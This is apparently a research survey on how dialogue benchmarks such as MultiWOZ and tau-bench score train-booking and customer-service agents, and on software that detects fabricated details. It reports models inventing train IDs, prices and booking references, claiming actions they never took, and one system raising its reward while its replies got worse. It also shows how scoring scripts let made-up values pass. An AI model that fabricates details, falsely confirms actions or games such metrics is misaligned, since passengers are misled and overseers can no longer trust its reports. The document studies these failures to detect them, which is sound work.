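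Papers calculate BLEU from matches added up over the whole test set, which hides how much the scores of single replies vary. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a score of 19.47 for a system called MTTOD, although 4,686 of its 7,372 replies scored below 1. On MultiWOZ, BLEU usually compares replies that have placeholders instead of details such as times, so confusing 13:01 with 13:10 would not lower the score.

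Entity F1 ignores the wording and compares only the values:

- P = correct values in the reply / all values in the reply
- R = correct values in the reply / all values in the clerk's reply
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A value counts as correct if the clerk used it too. The clerk's sentence has three values. The mixed-record reply "TR1408 leaves at 13:01 and arrives at 15:44" contains two of them, so its P, R and F1 are all 0.67. The reply "TR1408 leaves at 11:01 and arrives at 13:44" is true, and that train also meets the user's deadline, but its F1 is 0 because it contains none of the clerk's values. If the scoring program recognises values by looking them up in a list, a reply with an invented ID can score higher than both. "TR9041 leaves at 13:01 and arrives at 15:44" would have P = 1, R = 0.67 and F1 = 0.8, because the program would not recognise TR9041 as a value and so would not count it as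 an error.

Slot error rate suits systems that turn a planned list of slots into a sentence:

slot error rate = (missing slots + redundant slots) / all slots in the plan

If the plan is to give a train's ID, departure time and arrival time, the reply "TR2716 leaves at 13:01 and costs 75.10 pounds" omits the arrival time and adds a price. Its error rate is 2/3, or 67%, although everything in it is true. The reply "TR2716 leaves at 15:44 and arrives at 13:01" swaps the two times, but its error rate is zero if the program only checks that each planned value is present.

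### How an invented train gets full marks

Inform is the percentage of conversations in which the system offered a suitable item for every part of the user's goal, and Success is the percentage in which it also provided all the requested details. Many papers combine these with BLEU into one score, which *Simulated Chats for Building Dialog Systems* (2020) gives as BLEU + 0.5 × (Inform + Success).

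The code shows what "offered a suitable item" means in practice. *metric.py*, the scoring script published with a system called LABES, handles a train enquiry as follows:

1. It looks for the placeholder [value_id] in the system's reply, in a turn labelled as being about trains.
2. If the placeholder is there, the script takes the belief state and queries the database itself.
3. It treats all the trains that this query returns as the system's offer.
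4. It runs a second query with the user's true goal, and gives credit if at least one train is in both sets of results.

For the Friday trip to Birmingham, both queries return TR1408 and TR2716 if the belief state is right, and the system gets credit. The script doesn't check which train the passenger would have read about, so the score would stay the same even if a faulty program later filled [value_id] with the wrong ID.

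A model that writes real values raises a further difficulty, because this script does not recognise a plain "TR2716" as an offer. Someone has to convert the reply to placeholders first, and the result then depends on the conversion rules. *multiwoz_preprocess.py*, from the same code, contains rules for converting the human replies in the dataset. It replaces any "TR" followed by four digits with [value_id], without checking that the train exists. Times have to be in a list of known values, and booking references in a list taken from the dataset. The same rules would change a model's replies like this:

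| Model's reply | Converted reply |
|---|---|
| "TR2716 leaves at 13:01" (correct) | [value_id] leaves at [value_leave] |
| "TR9041 leaves at 13:01" (nonexistent ID) | [value_id] leaves at [value_leave] |
| "TR1408 leaves at 13:01" (mixed-record error) | [value_id] leaves at [value_leave] |
| "TR2716 leaves at 13:07" (a time no train has) | [value_id] leaves at 13:07 |
| "Your reference is K7QW2MXD" (invented) | your reference is k7qw2mxd |

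The first three replies become identical, so any score calculated afterwards is the same for all three. Any number before "pounds" also becomes [value_price], and "there are five" becomes the same text as "there are two".

The invented reference is not in the list, so it stays visible and earns no credit. A genuine new reference from live booking software would also be missing from the list and would be treated the same way. A reference that the model had memorized from the training data would be in the list, so it would be replaced with [value_reference].

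The time 13:07 also stays visible, but it can only affect BLEU. For Success, the script checks five kinds of detail: phone number, address, postcode, booking reference and ID. Only the booking reference and ID apply to trains, so a wrong departure time, arrival time or price cannot lower Success, even if the user asked for it.

The script is even more lenient when the user's goal does not include the train's ID. In that case, it marks the train part of the goal as matched even if the system never offers a train. Suppose a user wants only the price and travel time, and the system falsely replies that no trains fit. The system would still get full credit for both Inform and Success.

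For a booking, the script requires [value_reference] in the reply and the word "booked" or "ok" in the database information stored with that turn. It does not make a booking or check whether one exists.

Inform catches some wrong queries. If the belief state has Saturday instead of Friday, the script's first query returns TR4190, which is not among the Friday trains, so the system gets no credit. A truthful reply about TR4190 therefore fails, even though a reply with the invented TR9041 passes. Researchers can also remove this check by switching on an option that uses the correct belief state in place of the system's own.

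### Scoring 13 systems again

These details apply to one script, and other scripts differ. In 2021, Nekvinda and Dušek re-evaluated 13 systems (seven end-to-end models and six designed mainly to choose good replies) under conditions as similar as possible. They concluded that the published figures could not be compared directly.

One reason was that some scripts picked a record at random from those that matched the belief state and checked whether it suited the user, so the same replies could get a different score each time the script ran. *metric.py* still contains the line that made the random choice, but its developers disabled it and kept the whole list of matches instead.

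Scripts also had different rules for what counted as a match. Suppose the system misses the 16:15 deadline, so its query returns TR1408, TR2716 and TR3352, which arrives at 17:44. Whether it gets credit depends on the rule:

| Rule | Chance of credit |
|---|---|
| One train, picked at random, must suit the user | 2 in 3 |
| At least one train must suit the user | Certain |
| Every train must suit the user | None |

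The second rule, which *metric.py* uses, favours vague belief states. A system that recorded only "Friday" would retrieve every Friday train in the database, including the right ones.

Placeholder style also affects the scores. *Simulated Chats for Building Dialog Systems* used the original MultiWOZ placeholders and scoring scripts for all its comparisons, and two earlier systems, SOLOIST and MinTL, scored slightly lower than in their own papers. A small lead on Inform or Success may therefore come from the scoring setup rather than the system.

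Nekvinda and Dušek also found problems with the benchmark itself, including unsatisfactory data preprocessing, a rigid database, and metrics that are insufficient or not fully specified.

### Why recorded users never object

The usual MultiWOZ test replays recorded conversations. The system writes each reply, but the user's next message always comes from the recording, where the user was answering a human clerk.

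Cheng and colleagues call this "policy mismatch". In one of their examples, a user wants a taxi, and the system sensibly asks where the user is leaving from. The user's recorded reply is "I want to arrive by 12:45", because the clerk in the recorded conversation had asked something else.

The mismatch can make a good system look worse, but it also hides the consequences of a false statement. If the clerk offered TR2716 and the model generates TR9041, the recorded user still asks to book three tickets. A real passenger might try to book TR9041 and find that it doesn't exist. If the model's reply is that there are no trains, the recorded user still goes ahead with the booking, but a real one might give up or change the day of travel.

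### Simulated users

A live test lets the user respond to what the system actually wrote. Because paying people to do this is expensive, researchers often use a program in their place. Cheng and colleagues trained a language model on MultiWOZ to play the user. It starts with a goal, crosses off each part as the conversation deals with it, and writes its next message from whatever remains. They tested three systems both ways:

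| System | Inform, recorded users (%) | Inform, simulated users (%) | Success, recorded users (%) | Success, simulated users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 91.9 | 95.1 | 82.8 | 92.0 |
| PPTOD | 92.0 | 91.5 | 79.9 | 86.2 |
| MTTOD | 94.3 | 94.0 | 85.4 | 91.0 |

Success rose by 5.6 to 9.2 points, and UBAR overtook MTTOD. Cheng and colleagues conclude that policy mismatch had lowered the scores. That is plausible, but simulated users may also be easier to satisfy than people. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (2020) compared tests with simulated users and tests with people on MultiWOZ. The results were moderately correlated, but simulation greatly overestimated how well systems did with people.

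Simulation also lets researchers train a system to raise its own score. When Cheng and colleagues rewarded MTTOD and the simulated user for successful conversations, Inform reached 98.0% and Success 97.1%, but some replies got worse. When asked for a restaurant's postcode and phone number, the system answered "Cote is cb21uf", running the name and the postcode together. The scores depend on both of these details but not on grammar.

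Simulated users do not solve the problem of invented trains. Cheng and colleagues calculated Inform and Success the same way as before, and a simulated user who cannot see the timetable cannot know that 13:10 is wrong. People have the same difficulty. AuGPT's success rate in its competition fell once the organisers checked its answers against the database.

Some live tests check the values. thu-coai's *convlab2.evaluator package*, the documentation for a toolkit that tests dialogue systems, lists separate checks for whether the chosen item meets the user's conditions and whether the system answered every request. The first could reject a train that arrives too late. The second, as described, checks that the system gave an answer but not that the answer was correct.

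### Checking the database afterwards

Tests for tool-calling agents often take a different approach and look at what the agent did. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built simulated shops and an airline with working databases. The airline has 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A language model plays a customer with hidden instructions, and the agent can search and change the database through tools. Each task has only one correct outcome, which gives the reward

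r = r_action × r_output

r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and 0 otherwise. r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of text on a list prepared for the task. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much two different options would save. The agent has to make exactly the right return, and its messages have to include "54.04" and "41.64".

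This is a real advance on Inform and Success, because a false confirmation now has a consequence. If the agent says "I booked the train" without making the booking, the database has no new reservation and the task fails. Other false statements can still pass. Suppose a similar test for trains expects one booking, TR2716 for three people, and requires the text "225.30":

| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | Reward |
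|---|---|---|---|
| Books TR2716 and gives the correct total | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the total and says it booked TR2716, but makes no booking | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Books TR2716 and gives the total, but says it leaves at 13:10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Books TR2716 and gives the total, but invents the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Books TR2716, first says the total is 250 pounds, then 225.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding "13:01" to the required text would catch the wrong departure time in the third case. But the test only checks whether that text appears somewhere in the messages, so "TR2716 arrives at 13:01" would pass and the correct "1:01 PM" would fail. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full reward may not be enough to show that a conversation went well, for example when an agent processes a return before the customer has confirmed it.

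They also measure reliability by running each task several times. If c of n attempts succeed, the estimated chance that k attempts would all succeed is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The result is averaged over all tasks. For an agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, pass^1 is 75% and pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. This exposes occasional failures that a single run could miss, but only failures that change the reward. An agent that gave the wrong departure time in every attempt could still score 100%.

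Later benchmarks still check the database. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) resets the database before each session and counts any missing, extra or incorrect change as a failure. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that this method reduces a whole conversation to one yes-or-no check of how it ended.

A check of the final database misses the most when the user's request doesn't change the database. If a user only asks when TR2716 leaves, the correct final database is the same as the initial one. An agent that answers 13:10, or says there is no such train, leaves the database unchanged, so this check alone would pass both answers. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) turns MultiWOZ into a live test with a working database and uses 89 scenarios, all of which require bookings. It excludes "inform" tasks, in which a user only wants information, because they do not alter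 the database and so cannot be scored this way.

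## Can software detect a fabricated detail before the user sees it?

When a model finishes a reply, the application usually still has the search results in memory, so it can compare the two and hold back a reply that contains a detail the results don't support. This check has to work on new conversations, which don't come with a human clerk's reply for comparison as a benchmark does, and run fast enough not to keep the user waiting.

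### Looking up each value

In the simplest check, a program uses text patterns, such as "TR" followed by four digits, to find every ID, time and price in the reply. It converts each value to a standard format, so that 1:01 PM becomes 13:01, and looks for it in the search results. A stricter version requires all the values to come from a single record.

Suppose the search for Friday trains to Birmingham has returned TR1408 and TR2716. The two versions would treat these replies as follows:

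| Reply | True? | Values from any record | Values from one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "TR9041 leaves at 13:01" | No | Flag | Flag |
| "TR2716 leaves at 13:07" | No | Flag | Flag |
| "TR1408 leaves at 13:01" | No | Pass | Flag |
| "TR2716 leaves at 15:44" | No | Pass | Pass |
| "TR2716 leaves at ten past one" | No | Pass | Pass |
| "Five trains fit" | No | Pass | Pass |
| "No trains fit" | No | Pass | Pass |
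| "TR1408 leaves at 11:01 and TR2716 at 13:01" | Yes | Pass | Flag |
| "Three tickets cost £225.30" | Yes | Flag | Flag |

The stricter version catches the mixed-record error but rejects a correct comparison of two trains. A developer could apply it to each half of the comparison separately, but the program would then have to work out which time belongs to which train. To catch "TR2716 leaves at 15:44", it would also have to recognise that "leaves" refers to the departure slot.

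Correct arithmetic causes false alarms because the result may not be in any record. To avoid them, a program would have to follow rules like those Bogavelli and colleagues give their language-model judge, which must calculate the cost of changing a ticket as the new fare minus the old fare, plus any fees. If a passenger moved from a £60.08 ticket to a £75.10 one and paid a £10 fee, the correct charge would be £25.02, a figure that no search result contains. The judge must also convert between local time and UTC, and check every relevant field before flagging a figure.

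*COMPASS* puts package IDs in a separate list, so software doesn't have to find them in a sentence, but it would still miss a wrong time in the message.

### Receipts for tool calls

A program can check claims such as "no trains fit" or "five trains fit" against the number of results, even though they contain no ID or time to look up. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that creates a receipt each time the application runs a tool. The receipt records the tool's name, the number of results and the main facts in them. NabaOS signs it with a secret key that the language model never receives, so the model cannot forge a receipt.

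The model has to label each claim in its reply as a direct report, an inference or a statement that nothing was found, among other types, and name the receipt that supports it. NabaOS checks each type differently. If the claim is "no trains fit", it checks that the search returned zero results. If the claim is an inference, it checks only that the facts behind it exist. Claude supplied the labels in about 92% of replies and open-weight models in about 85%. NabaOS treats a reply without labels as unsupported.

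Basu tested it on 1,800 responses, two-thirds of which contained an error that he had inserted. The table gives the percentage of errors detected, for the four types most relevant to bookings:

| Inserted error | Text patterns (%) | NabaOS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 20 | 94.2 |
| Wrong number of results | 45 | 87.6 |
| Wrong value | 30 | 89.1 |
| False "nothing found" | 25 | 91.3 |

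This test used general text patterns, which were also meant to catch invented citations and misplaced hedging. A program written for one railway's IDs and times would probably do better. Inserted errors may also be easier to find than those a model makes itself.

Comparing counts can cause false alarms too. If a search returned three trains and one arrived after the user's deadline, "two trains fit" would be true but would not match the receipt. Checking against receipts also cannot catch a wrong query, such as a search for the wrong day.

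### Training a network to find contradictions

Rules cannot cover every wording, so researchers have also trained networks to judge whole replies. In 2021, Qin and colleagues built the CI-ToD dataset for this purpose from KVRET, the set of in-car conversations. It has 3,190 dialogues, each ending with a system reply. Three labels show whether that reply conflicts with the user's latest message, the earlier conversation or the database.

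A program created database errors by replacing a value in the reply with a different one, such as "gas station" with "grocery store". People wrote the other two kinds of error by hand, and three annotators checked each example. About 65% of the replies have at least one error.

The best of the eight networks they trained was BART, the language model that Qian and colleagues also used in their memorisation test. F1 here combines the share of BART's flags that were right with the share of errors that it flagged:

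| Measure | BART | People |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the database (F1) | 0.761 | 0.920 |
| Conflict with the latest message (F1) | 0.744 | 0.962 |
| Conflict with the earlier conversation (F1) | 0.510 | 0.805 |
| All three labels right | 51.3% | 93.2% |

A program that marked every reply as consistent would get all three labels right about 35% of the time, so BART's 51.3% is a modest improvement.

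BART made some of its mistakes on large tables. In one example, it flagged a correct reply when the database had 49 rows. BART could read only 512 tokens, but a network called Longformer, which could read 3,000, did slightly worse overall, at 49.7%. BART also missed a contradiction between "2 miles" early in a conversation and "3 miles" later. Requests such as "can i have the address" were also difficult, because the network has to work out which restaurant the driver means.

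Qin and colleagues also used BART to rate the replies of four dialogue systems, and its ratings correlated with human judgements at 0.9. A detector can therefore be useful for ranking systems, where its mistakes partly average out, even if it is too unreliable for deciding whether to show a particular reply.

The automatic substitutions make it hard to know how BART would do on real errors. A value picked at random may look out of place, while a model that misreads a timetable is more likely to give the time of the next train, which looks normal.

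### Choosing more realistic errors

Pan, Cadamuro and Groh, in *Exploring Hallucinations in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Narrow Domains* (2025), tried to make artificial errors more plausible. For each MultiWOZ conversation, they treated the replies from other conversations as possible errors and gave each one a score:

S_h = S_r − S_s

S_r measures how closely the candidate relates to the conversation, and S_s measures how similar it is to the correct reply. The candidate with the highest S_h is used as the error. In one conversation about a cheap guesthouse, the correct reply is "What area of town?" The candidate with the highest S_h was "I don't have anything in that area. Can I look somewhere else?", which is on topic but wrong.

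The formula, relatedness minus similarity, gives low scores to replies with small errors in a time. Suppose the correct reply is "TR2716 leaves at 13:01". The same sentence with 13:10 might have a relatedness of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95, for a score of −0.05. "There are no trains on Friday" might have 0.7 and 0.3, for a score of 0.4. The method would choose the reply about Friday, so the examples used to train a detector would include few replies with a single wrong digit.

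DistilBERT, a small language model trained on these examples, was right 85.18% of the time on artificial errors in MultiWOZ replies, compared with 82.17% for GPT-4. GPT-4 did better on M2M, a second set of conversations, with 86.88% against 78.13%.

Pan and colleagues tested the detector and GPT-4 on 500 real ChatGPT outputs for each step of a dialogue system. On the final replies, the detector was 81.40% accurate and GPT-4 was 77.07% accurate. But human annotators had found errors in only 88 of the 500 replies, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right 82.4% of the time. On the step that chooses the next action, where the system uses the database results, the detector scored 70.13% and GPT-4 scored 70.73%, while never flagging anything would have scored 71.2%. A detector with this accuracy can still be useful if it catches many errors, but the accuracy figures don't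 show whether it does.

### Detectors for tool-calling models

*ToolHACE* provides a newer and much larger test, with 48,741 examples. Many of its errors come from changing the tool's result and leaving the reply unchanged. If a program changes a departure time in the result from 13:01 to 11:01, a reply that gives 13:01 becomes wrong.

Current models were poor at detecting replies with a wrong value when they had only written instructions. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 each had an F1 of about 55 out of 100 for such replies. Adding worked examples to the instructions did not help.

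The choice of training data made a large difference. Qwen3.5-2B, a model small enough to run with little compute, reached an F1 of 92.8 for wrong values after training on *ToolHACE*, and 94.8 for replies that offer or claim an action no available tool can perform, such as a booking. The same model reached only 70.5 for wrong values when trained on RAGTruth, a set of errors in replies based on documents and tables.

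The difference suggests that a railway should train its detector on examples from its own assistant. It may also mean that the detector partly learned to recognise the editing. One method of making errors changes each value in the tool's result independently, which can produce a contradictory record, such as a train that arrives before it departs. The dataset also includes errors that small models made on their own, but these are not scored separately.

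### Solving for a consistent conversation

Labruna and colleagues treat a conversation as a constraint satisfaction problem, a puzzle in which each blank must take a value and all the values must obey a set of rules. The blanks, or variables, are the places where the conversation mentions a slot value or a number of matching records. There are six types of rule:

| Constraint | Meaning | Train example |
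|---|---|---|
| C1: x₁ ∈ V | The value is of the right type | "leaves from x₁" needs a place |
| C2: x₁ = x₂ | Two mentions of the same thing agree | The user and the system both have Friday |
| C3: x₁ ≠ x₂ | Values listed together differ | "on Friday or Saturday" |
| C4: no record has x₁ | A claim that nothing fits is true | "no trains to x₁" |
| C5: some record has x₁ and x₂ | A claim that something fits is true | "trains to x₁ on x₂" |
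| C6: the number of records with x₂ is x₁ | The stated number is right | "x₁ trains to x₂" |

In their main example, the database has two Spanish restaurants, Taberna and Espana, and a Lebanese one, Beirut. The system tells the user there are three Spanish restaurants. The user asks for a cheap one, and the system offers Beirut, adding that it serves Lebanese food. A word-by-word database lookup would not flag the offer, because Beirut is listed as a cheap Lebanese restaurant.

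A program called a constraint solver finds all the sets of values that obey the rules. "Three" breaks C6, because only two records have food = Spanish. "Lebanese" breaks C2, because the user asked for Spanish food. The solver then looks for the valid set closest to the actual conversation. Here that requires three changes: "three" becomes "two", "Lebanese" becomes "Spanish" and "Beirut" becomes "Taberna".

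The smallest repair can be wrong. "TR1408 leaves at 13:01" becomes true if the time changes to 11:01 or the ID changes to TR2716. Both repairs change one value, and the correct one depends only on which train the user chose. The method also outputs only a list of changes, so another program would have to rewrite the sentence.

To test the solver, Labruna and colleagues used 108 MultiWOZ conversations, each with its own small database. They introduced errors into half of them by changing slot values at random. The solver then had to decide whether each conversation was consistent:

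| How the program found the variables | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Human labels, whole conversation | 91.6 |
| Human labels, one turn at a time | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 75.9 |

The solver applies its rules exactly, but it needs a correct list of variables. Most of the mistakes in the last row came from GPT-4o marking the variables imperfectly. If it overlooked the word "three" in the restaurant conversation, the solver would have no number to check. The single-turn result shows how much detection depends on the earlier conversation, since an offer of Lebanese food looks fine without the request for Spanish.

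The test used only 108 conversations, so these percentages are rough. They may also be too high, because the solver's output helped determine which faulty MultiWOZ conversations were removed before the test. GPT-4o's final instructions limited it to area, food and price, so the 75.9% doesn't cover train IDs or times.

Some rules would need adjusting for trains. Taken literally, C3 would reject "TR1408 costs £75.10 and TR2716 costs £75.10", although both prices are right.

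### Checking one claim at a time

Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, have a language model do the whole check in small steps. The model first splits a reply into separate claims. It then compares each claim with a reference text and with the claims it has already accepted from earlier replies. If it cannot verify a claim, it chooses one of four labels. "TR2716 leaves at 13:10, has a café and is a pleasant way to travel" might produce:

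- **Contradicted:** TR2716 leaves at 13:10, because the record has 13:01.
- **Lacking evidence:** TR2716 has a café, because the record has no information about one.
- **Out of scope:** TR2716 is pleasant, which is an opinion.

The fourth label, abstention, covers statements such as "I don't know the platform". With these labels, an application could block the wrong time without also blocking the opinion or the abstention.

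Lewis and colleagues tested VISTA on four sets of open conversations based on short documents. Using GPT-5, VISTA correctly identified whether a reply was fully supported in 60.2% to 87.2% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 57.4% to 70.0% when GPT-5 checked each reply in a single step. Some of the remaining errors may be in the test labels, since new annotators disagreed with the original ones on 26.4% of the replies they examined.

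VISTA was much weaker at detecting when a speaker contradicted an earlier statement. With GPT-5, its F1 on a separate dataset was 24.9, because the model was not given the full conversation when it checked each claim. Providing it raised F1 to 86.1. GPT-5 did slightly better, at 89.1, when it checked the whole reply in one step.

These results probably apply only partly to train bookings. A train record is short and has exact fields, so "TR2716 leaves at 13:01" should be easier to verify than the remarks typical of the test conversations, such as one about Elvis Presley. But VISTA accepts only claims that its sources directly support, so it might reject the correct total of £225.30. To judge "two trains fit", the model would have to count records, and none of the four datasets tests that. Lewis and colleagues write that the method could "in principle" work for task-oriented dialogue, but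 did not try it.

VISTA's memory of earlier claims includes out-of-scope claims as well as verified ones. If VISTA misclassified "I booked the train" as an unverifiable personal statement, it could later use that sentence as evidence that the booking exists.

Checking a full conversation took between 10 seconds and 3 minutes. *TEA-Bench* (2026) describes a similar check that runs after every reply and compares each fact with the user's statements and the tool results. That is closer to what a booking assistant needs, but the check was used on simulated emotional support conversations.

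### False alarms and delay

Basu compared several methods on the same 1,800 responses, 600 of which contained no error:

| Method | Errors detected (%) | False alarms (%) | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 35 | 8 | 2 ms |
| Asking the model twice and comparing | 45 | 12 | 3–5 s |
| Similarity between claim and tool result | 52 | 18 | 1–2 s |
| Small trained classifier | 68 | 10 | 50 ms |
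| NabaOS receipts | 91 | 4 | 12 ms |

The similarity check had the most false alarms because it often rejected correct paraphrases. It is also badly suited to train times, since "leaves at 13:01" and "leaves at 13:10" are almost identical as text.

The test contains equal numbers of six types of error, so the overall detection rates in the table should match the averages across types. The table gives 91% for NabaOS and 35% for text patterns, but the averages are about 87% and 25%. The ranking is the same either way, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

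When most replies are correct, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 replies contain a fabricated detail. At the rates in the table, NabaOS would flag about 18 of them, along with 39 of the 980 correct replies. Only about a third of its flags would be correct, and about two replies with fabricated details would still reach users.

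False alarms were far more common in a test with working tools. In *Epistemic Guard*, Maxwell (2026) checked whether replies claimed actions that the tools had not completed. His program, much like NabaOS, keeps signed records of tool calls, and it uses a small language model to find sentences that claim a completed action. He ran 60 exchanges in which the tools sometimes failed, rejected a request or crashed.

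The program caught 25 of the 26 false claims, with a median delay of 9 milliseconds, but it also flagged 38% of the replies without such an error. In some of these false alarms, the reply accurately reported that an attempt had failed. Text patterns combined with the tool records caught none of the false claims, which suggests that fixed patterns cannot reliably recognise the many ways of claiming that an action was completed.

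This was a small test by one author, using software tools rather than a booking system. It is still more relevant to false confirmations than the tests with inserted errors, because the models wrote the false claims themselves. The program checks only claims about actions, so it would not catch a wrong departure time.

### Rewrite, block or hand over

When software flags a reply, the application can ask the model to try again. Maxwell's program writes the model a message listing the unsupported statements. He accepts many false alarms because each one leads only to another attempt, whereas a missed error could mislead the user. The application should also check the new reply, but it should not repeat the tool calls, because repeating them after a false alarm about a genuine confirmation could create a second booking.

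A second model can also review the first one's output. *Bridging Reasoning and Action* (2026) describes a task-oriented dialogue system in which two language-model roles check each other's output. In MultiWOZ dialogues based on 200 user goals, this step significantly reduced the share of dialogues with fabricated details and the share with contradictions.

Blocking a reply makes sense when a wrong statement would do serious harm. NabaOS lets developers choose whether to block a reply, show it with a warning or let it pass, and Basu suggests blocking for an assistant that trades shares. A train-booking application could block "I booked the train" unless the booking software had returned a reference. But if it blocks a true confirmation, the passenger may try to book again. The application can avoid this by displaying the booking software's own result.

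*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service assistant, already in use, that checks the evidence behind every reply. If the assistant cannot resolve a conversation, a staff member takes over and sees the attempted reply next to the evidence the system found.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that people check outputs at 74% of the surveyed teams, while 52% use a language model as a judge and 42% use fixed rules. Some teams send replies to an expert when the judge has low confidence, and also review a random sample of the rest. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which tests models as auditors of conversations, lets them answer "uncertain". An application could ask a person to review those cases.

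A check on the reply comes too late if the model has already booked the wrong train. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) describes a classifier that uses the model's internal activity as it writes a tool call to estimate the risk of hallucination. If the risk is too high, the application can block the call, ask the model to correct it or ask the user to confirm. The tests focused on mathematical tools, so they are weak evidence of how well the classifier would recognise a wrong train ID. A railway could instead show the user the chosen train's record before every booking and run the call only after the user accepts it.

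## How often do language models with database access still invent details?

No published study seems to report how often models invent train IDs, times and booking references when the database search works. The closest figures come from Cao and colleagues, who found misreported data in 1% to 55% of simulated airline and shop conversations, depending on the model and the task. Most of the older, higher figures that people often quote count other kinds of error.

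### Early tests of ChatGPT

In Hudeček and Dušek's 2023 experiments, correct belief states helped ChatGPT even when its instructions contained no examples, raising its Success rate from 31% to 47%. Even with correct belief states, ChatGPT failed in 53% of conversations without examples and 32% of those with them. The Success rate doesn't identify the causes of failure, so Hudeček and Dušek read about 20 failed conversations for each of the five models.

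Hudeček and Dušek found that in about 10–20% of the conversations they read, the model had written something its input did not support, such as offering a place that was not in the database. All five models did this, and they thought better instructions were unlikely to fix it. They read only failed conversations, so this range does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. The models were also supposed to write placeholders for details such as times and addresses, which gave them fewer chances to invent those details.

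GPT-NeoXT and OPT-IML also often kept writing after the end of their reply, and sometimes made up the user's next messages. They overran in this way in more than half of their failed conversations. In about 10% of cases, Tk-Instruct copied the belief state from an example in its instructions, so the program would have searched the database using the example's requirements instead of the user's.

Six people then held 25 conversations with ChatGPT and 25 with Tk-Instruct. They judged 76% of the ChatGPT conversations successful and 64% of the Tk-Instruct ones. These figures are better than the automatic scores, probably because a person, unlike a recorded user, can correct a misunderstanding. The ChatGPT conversations needed about one clarification or correction each. But the questionnaire covered only success, corrections and whether the system had understood the request, not whether the details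 in its replies were true.

Pan and colleagues tested their detector on ChatGPT outputs, which also show how often each step went wrong. Three people labelled each output, and the majority decided whether it was faulty.

| Step | Faulty outputs (%) | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the topic | 6.0 | Chose "attraction" when the user wanted a taxi to a museum |
| Update the belief state | 17.0 | Recorded Kettle's Yard, a gallery, as an area of town |
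| Choose the next action | 28.8 | Recommended Middle Eastern food after the search had found no suitable restaurant |
| Write the reply | 17.6 | Offered "several options" for guesthouses when the plan was to ask which area the user wanted |

Pan and colleagues call all of these hallucinations. The first two are misunderstandings, which lead to a wrong search or a wrong topic. The other two could present the user with an unsupported offer, though neither contains an invented ID or time. The 17.6% is therefore the share of replies with any such fault. The share with a fabricated detail is lower unless every faulty reply contained one.

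The four rates show that a chain of separate calls was fragile at the time. If the steps failed independently, about 54% of turns would contain at least one fault (1 − 0.94 × 0.83 × 0.712 × 0.824).

### Where the figure of 59% comes from

Labruna and colleagues, citing their 2024 paper *Are you a Good Assistant?*, write that open-source models produce up to 59% of "per dialogue disalignments" with the database. In that paper, models received a database and had to write a whole conversation to fit it, including the user's messages.

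A booking assistant never has to do this, because it answers one person's request, usually from a few records that a search has already selected. The phrase "per dialogue" also leaves unclear whether the 59% refers to conversations or to the details within them. Either way, it does not mean that 59% of passengers would receive a wrong answer.

### Wrong facts in airline and shop conversations

Cao and colleagues provide the most useful recent figures, because they score errors in reported data separately from other faults. They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. GPT-4.1 played the customer, and each model attempted every task four times. GPT-5 then judged the transcripts, given the company's rules and the expected outcome.

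The table gives the percentage of conversations that failed each test, calculated from their scores:

| Model | Misreported data, retail | Misreported data, airline | Claims and actions differ, retail | Claims and actions differ, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 9 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 41 | 55 | 7 | 21 |

All three models had the same tools and databases, so access to correct data does not by itself keep a model from misreporting it. Mistral-Large-3 invented prices, confirmation numbers and flight details. GPT-5 misreported data in only 1% to 3% of conversations, but at that rate a service with 10,000 conversations a day would still give wrong data in 100 to 300 of them.

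A single error is enough for a conversation to fail, so the error rate per reply is lower. Mistral-Large-3's airline conversations averaged about six customer messages. If every reply had the same independent chance of an error, a 55% failure rate per conversation would mean that about one reply in eight was wrong.

An agent fails the test for misreported data if it makes up a flight number, but also if it adds up a refund incorrectly. Cao and colleagues mention both kinds of error in Mistral-Large-3's conversations but do not count them separately, so it is impossible to say what share of the 55% involved a detail with no source at all.

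The judge was fairly reliable when it reported an error. People confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen assessments, or 89.3%. They also read all 131 airline conversations that τ-bench had counted as successes but the judge had faulted, and agreed with the judge on 94–95% of them. In some of the others, the simulated customer had ended the conversation before the agent could act. These checks give little information about errors that the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations, which could have made its results look better.

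Some of those 131 conversations had a good result but still contained a wrong fact. Errors in reported data made up 5.4% of the violations that people found in them for GPT-5, 17.4% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 28.4% for Mistral-Large-3. Most of the remaining violations concerned company policy, such as a refund rule that the agent misstated or broke.

### Voice agents

A customer on the telephone cannot reread a reply or compare it with a record on the screen. *EVA-Bench*, by Bogavelli and colleagues, tests 12 voice agent systems on 213 scenarios about airline customer service, healthcare staff services and IT support, running each scenario five times per system. A simulated caller speaks to the agent, which uses tools to look up and change records.

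In seven of the systems, one program transcribes the caller's words, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. The other five use models that take in the audio directly.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, checks each conversation for five kinds of fault:

- a tool-call input that has no source
- an inaccurate report of a tool's result
- a breach or misstatement of company policy
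- a failure to ask when the caller's request is ambiguous
- any other statement to the caller that has no source.
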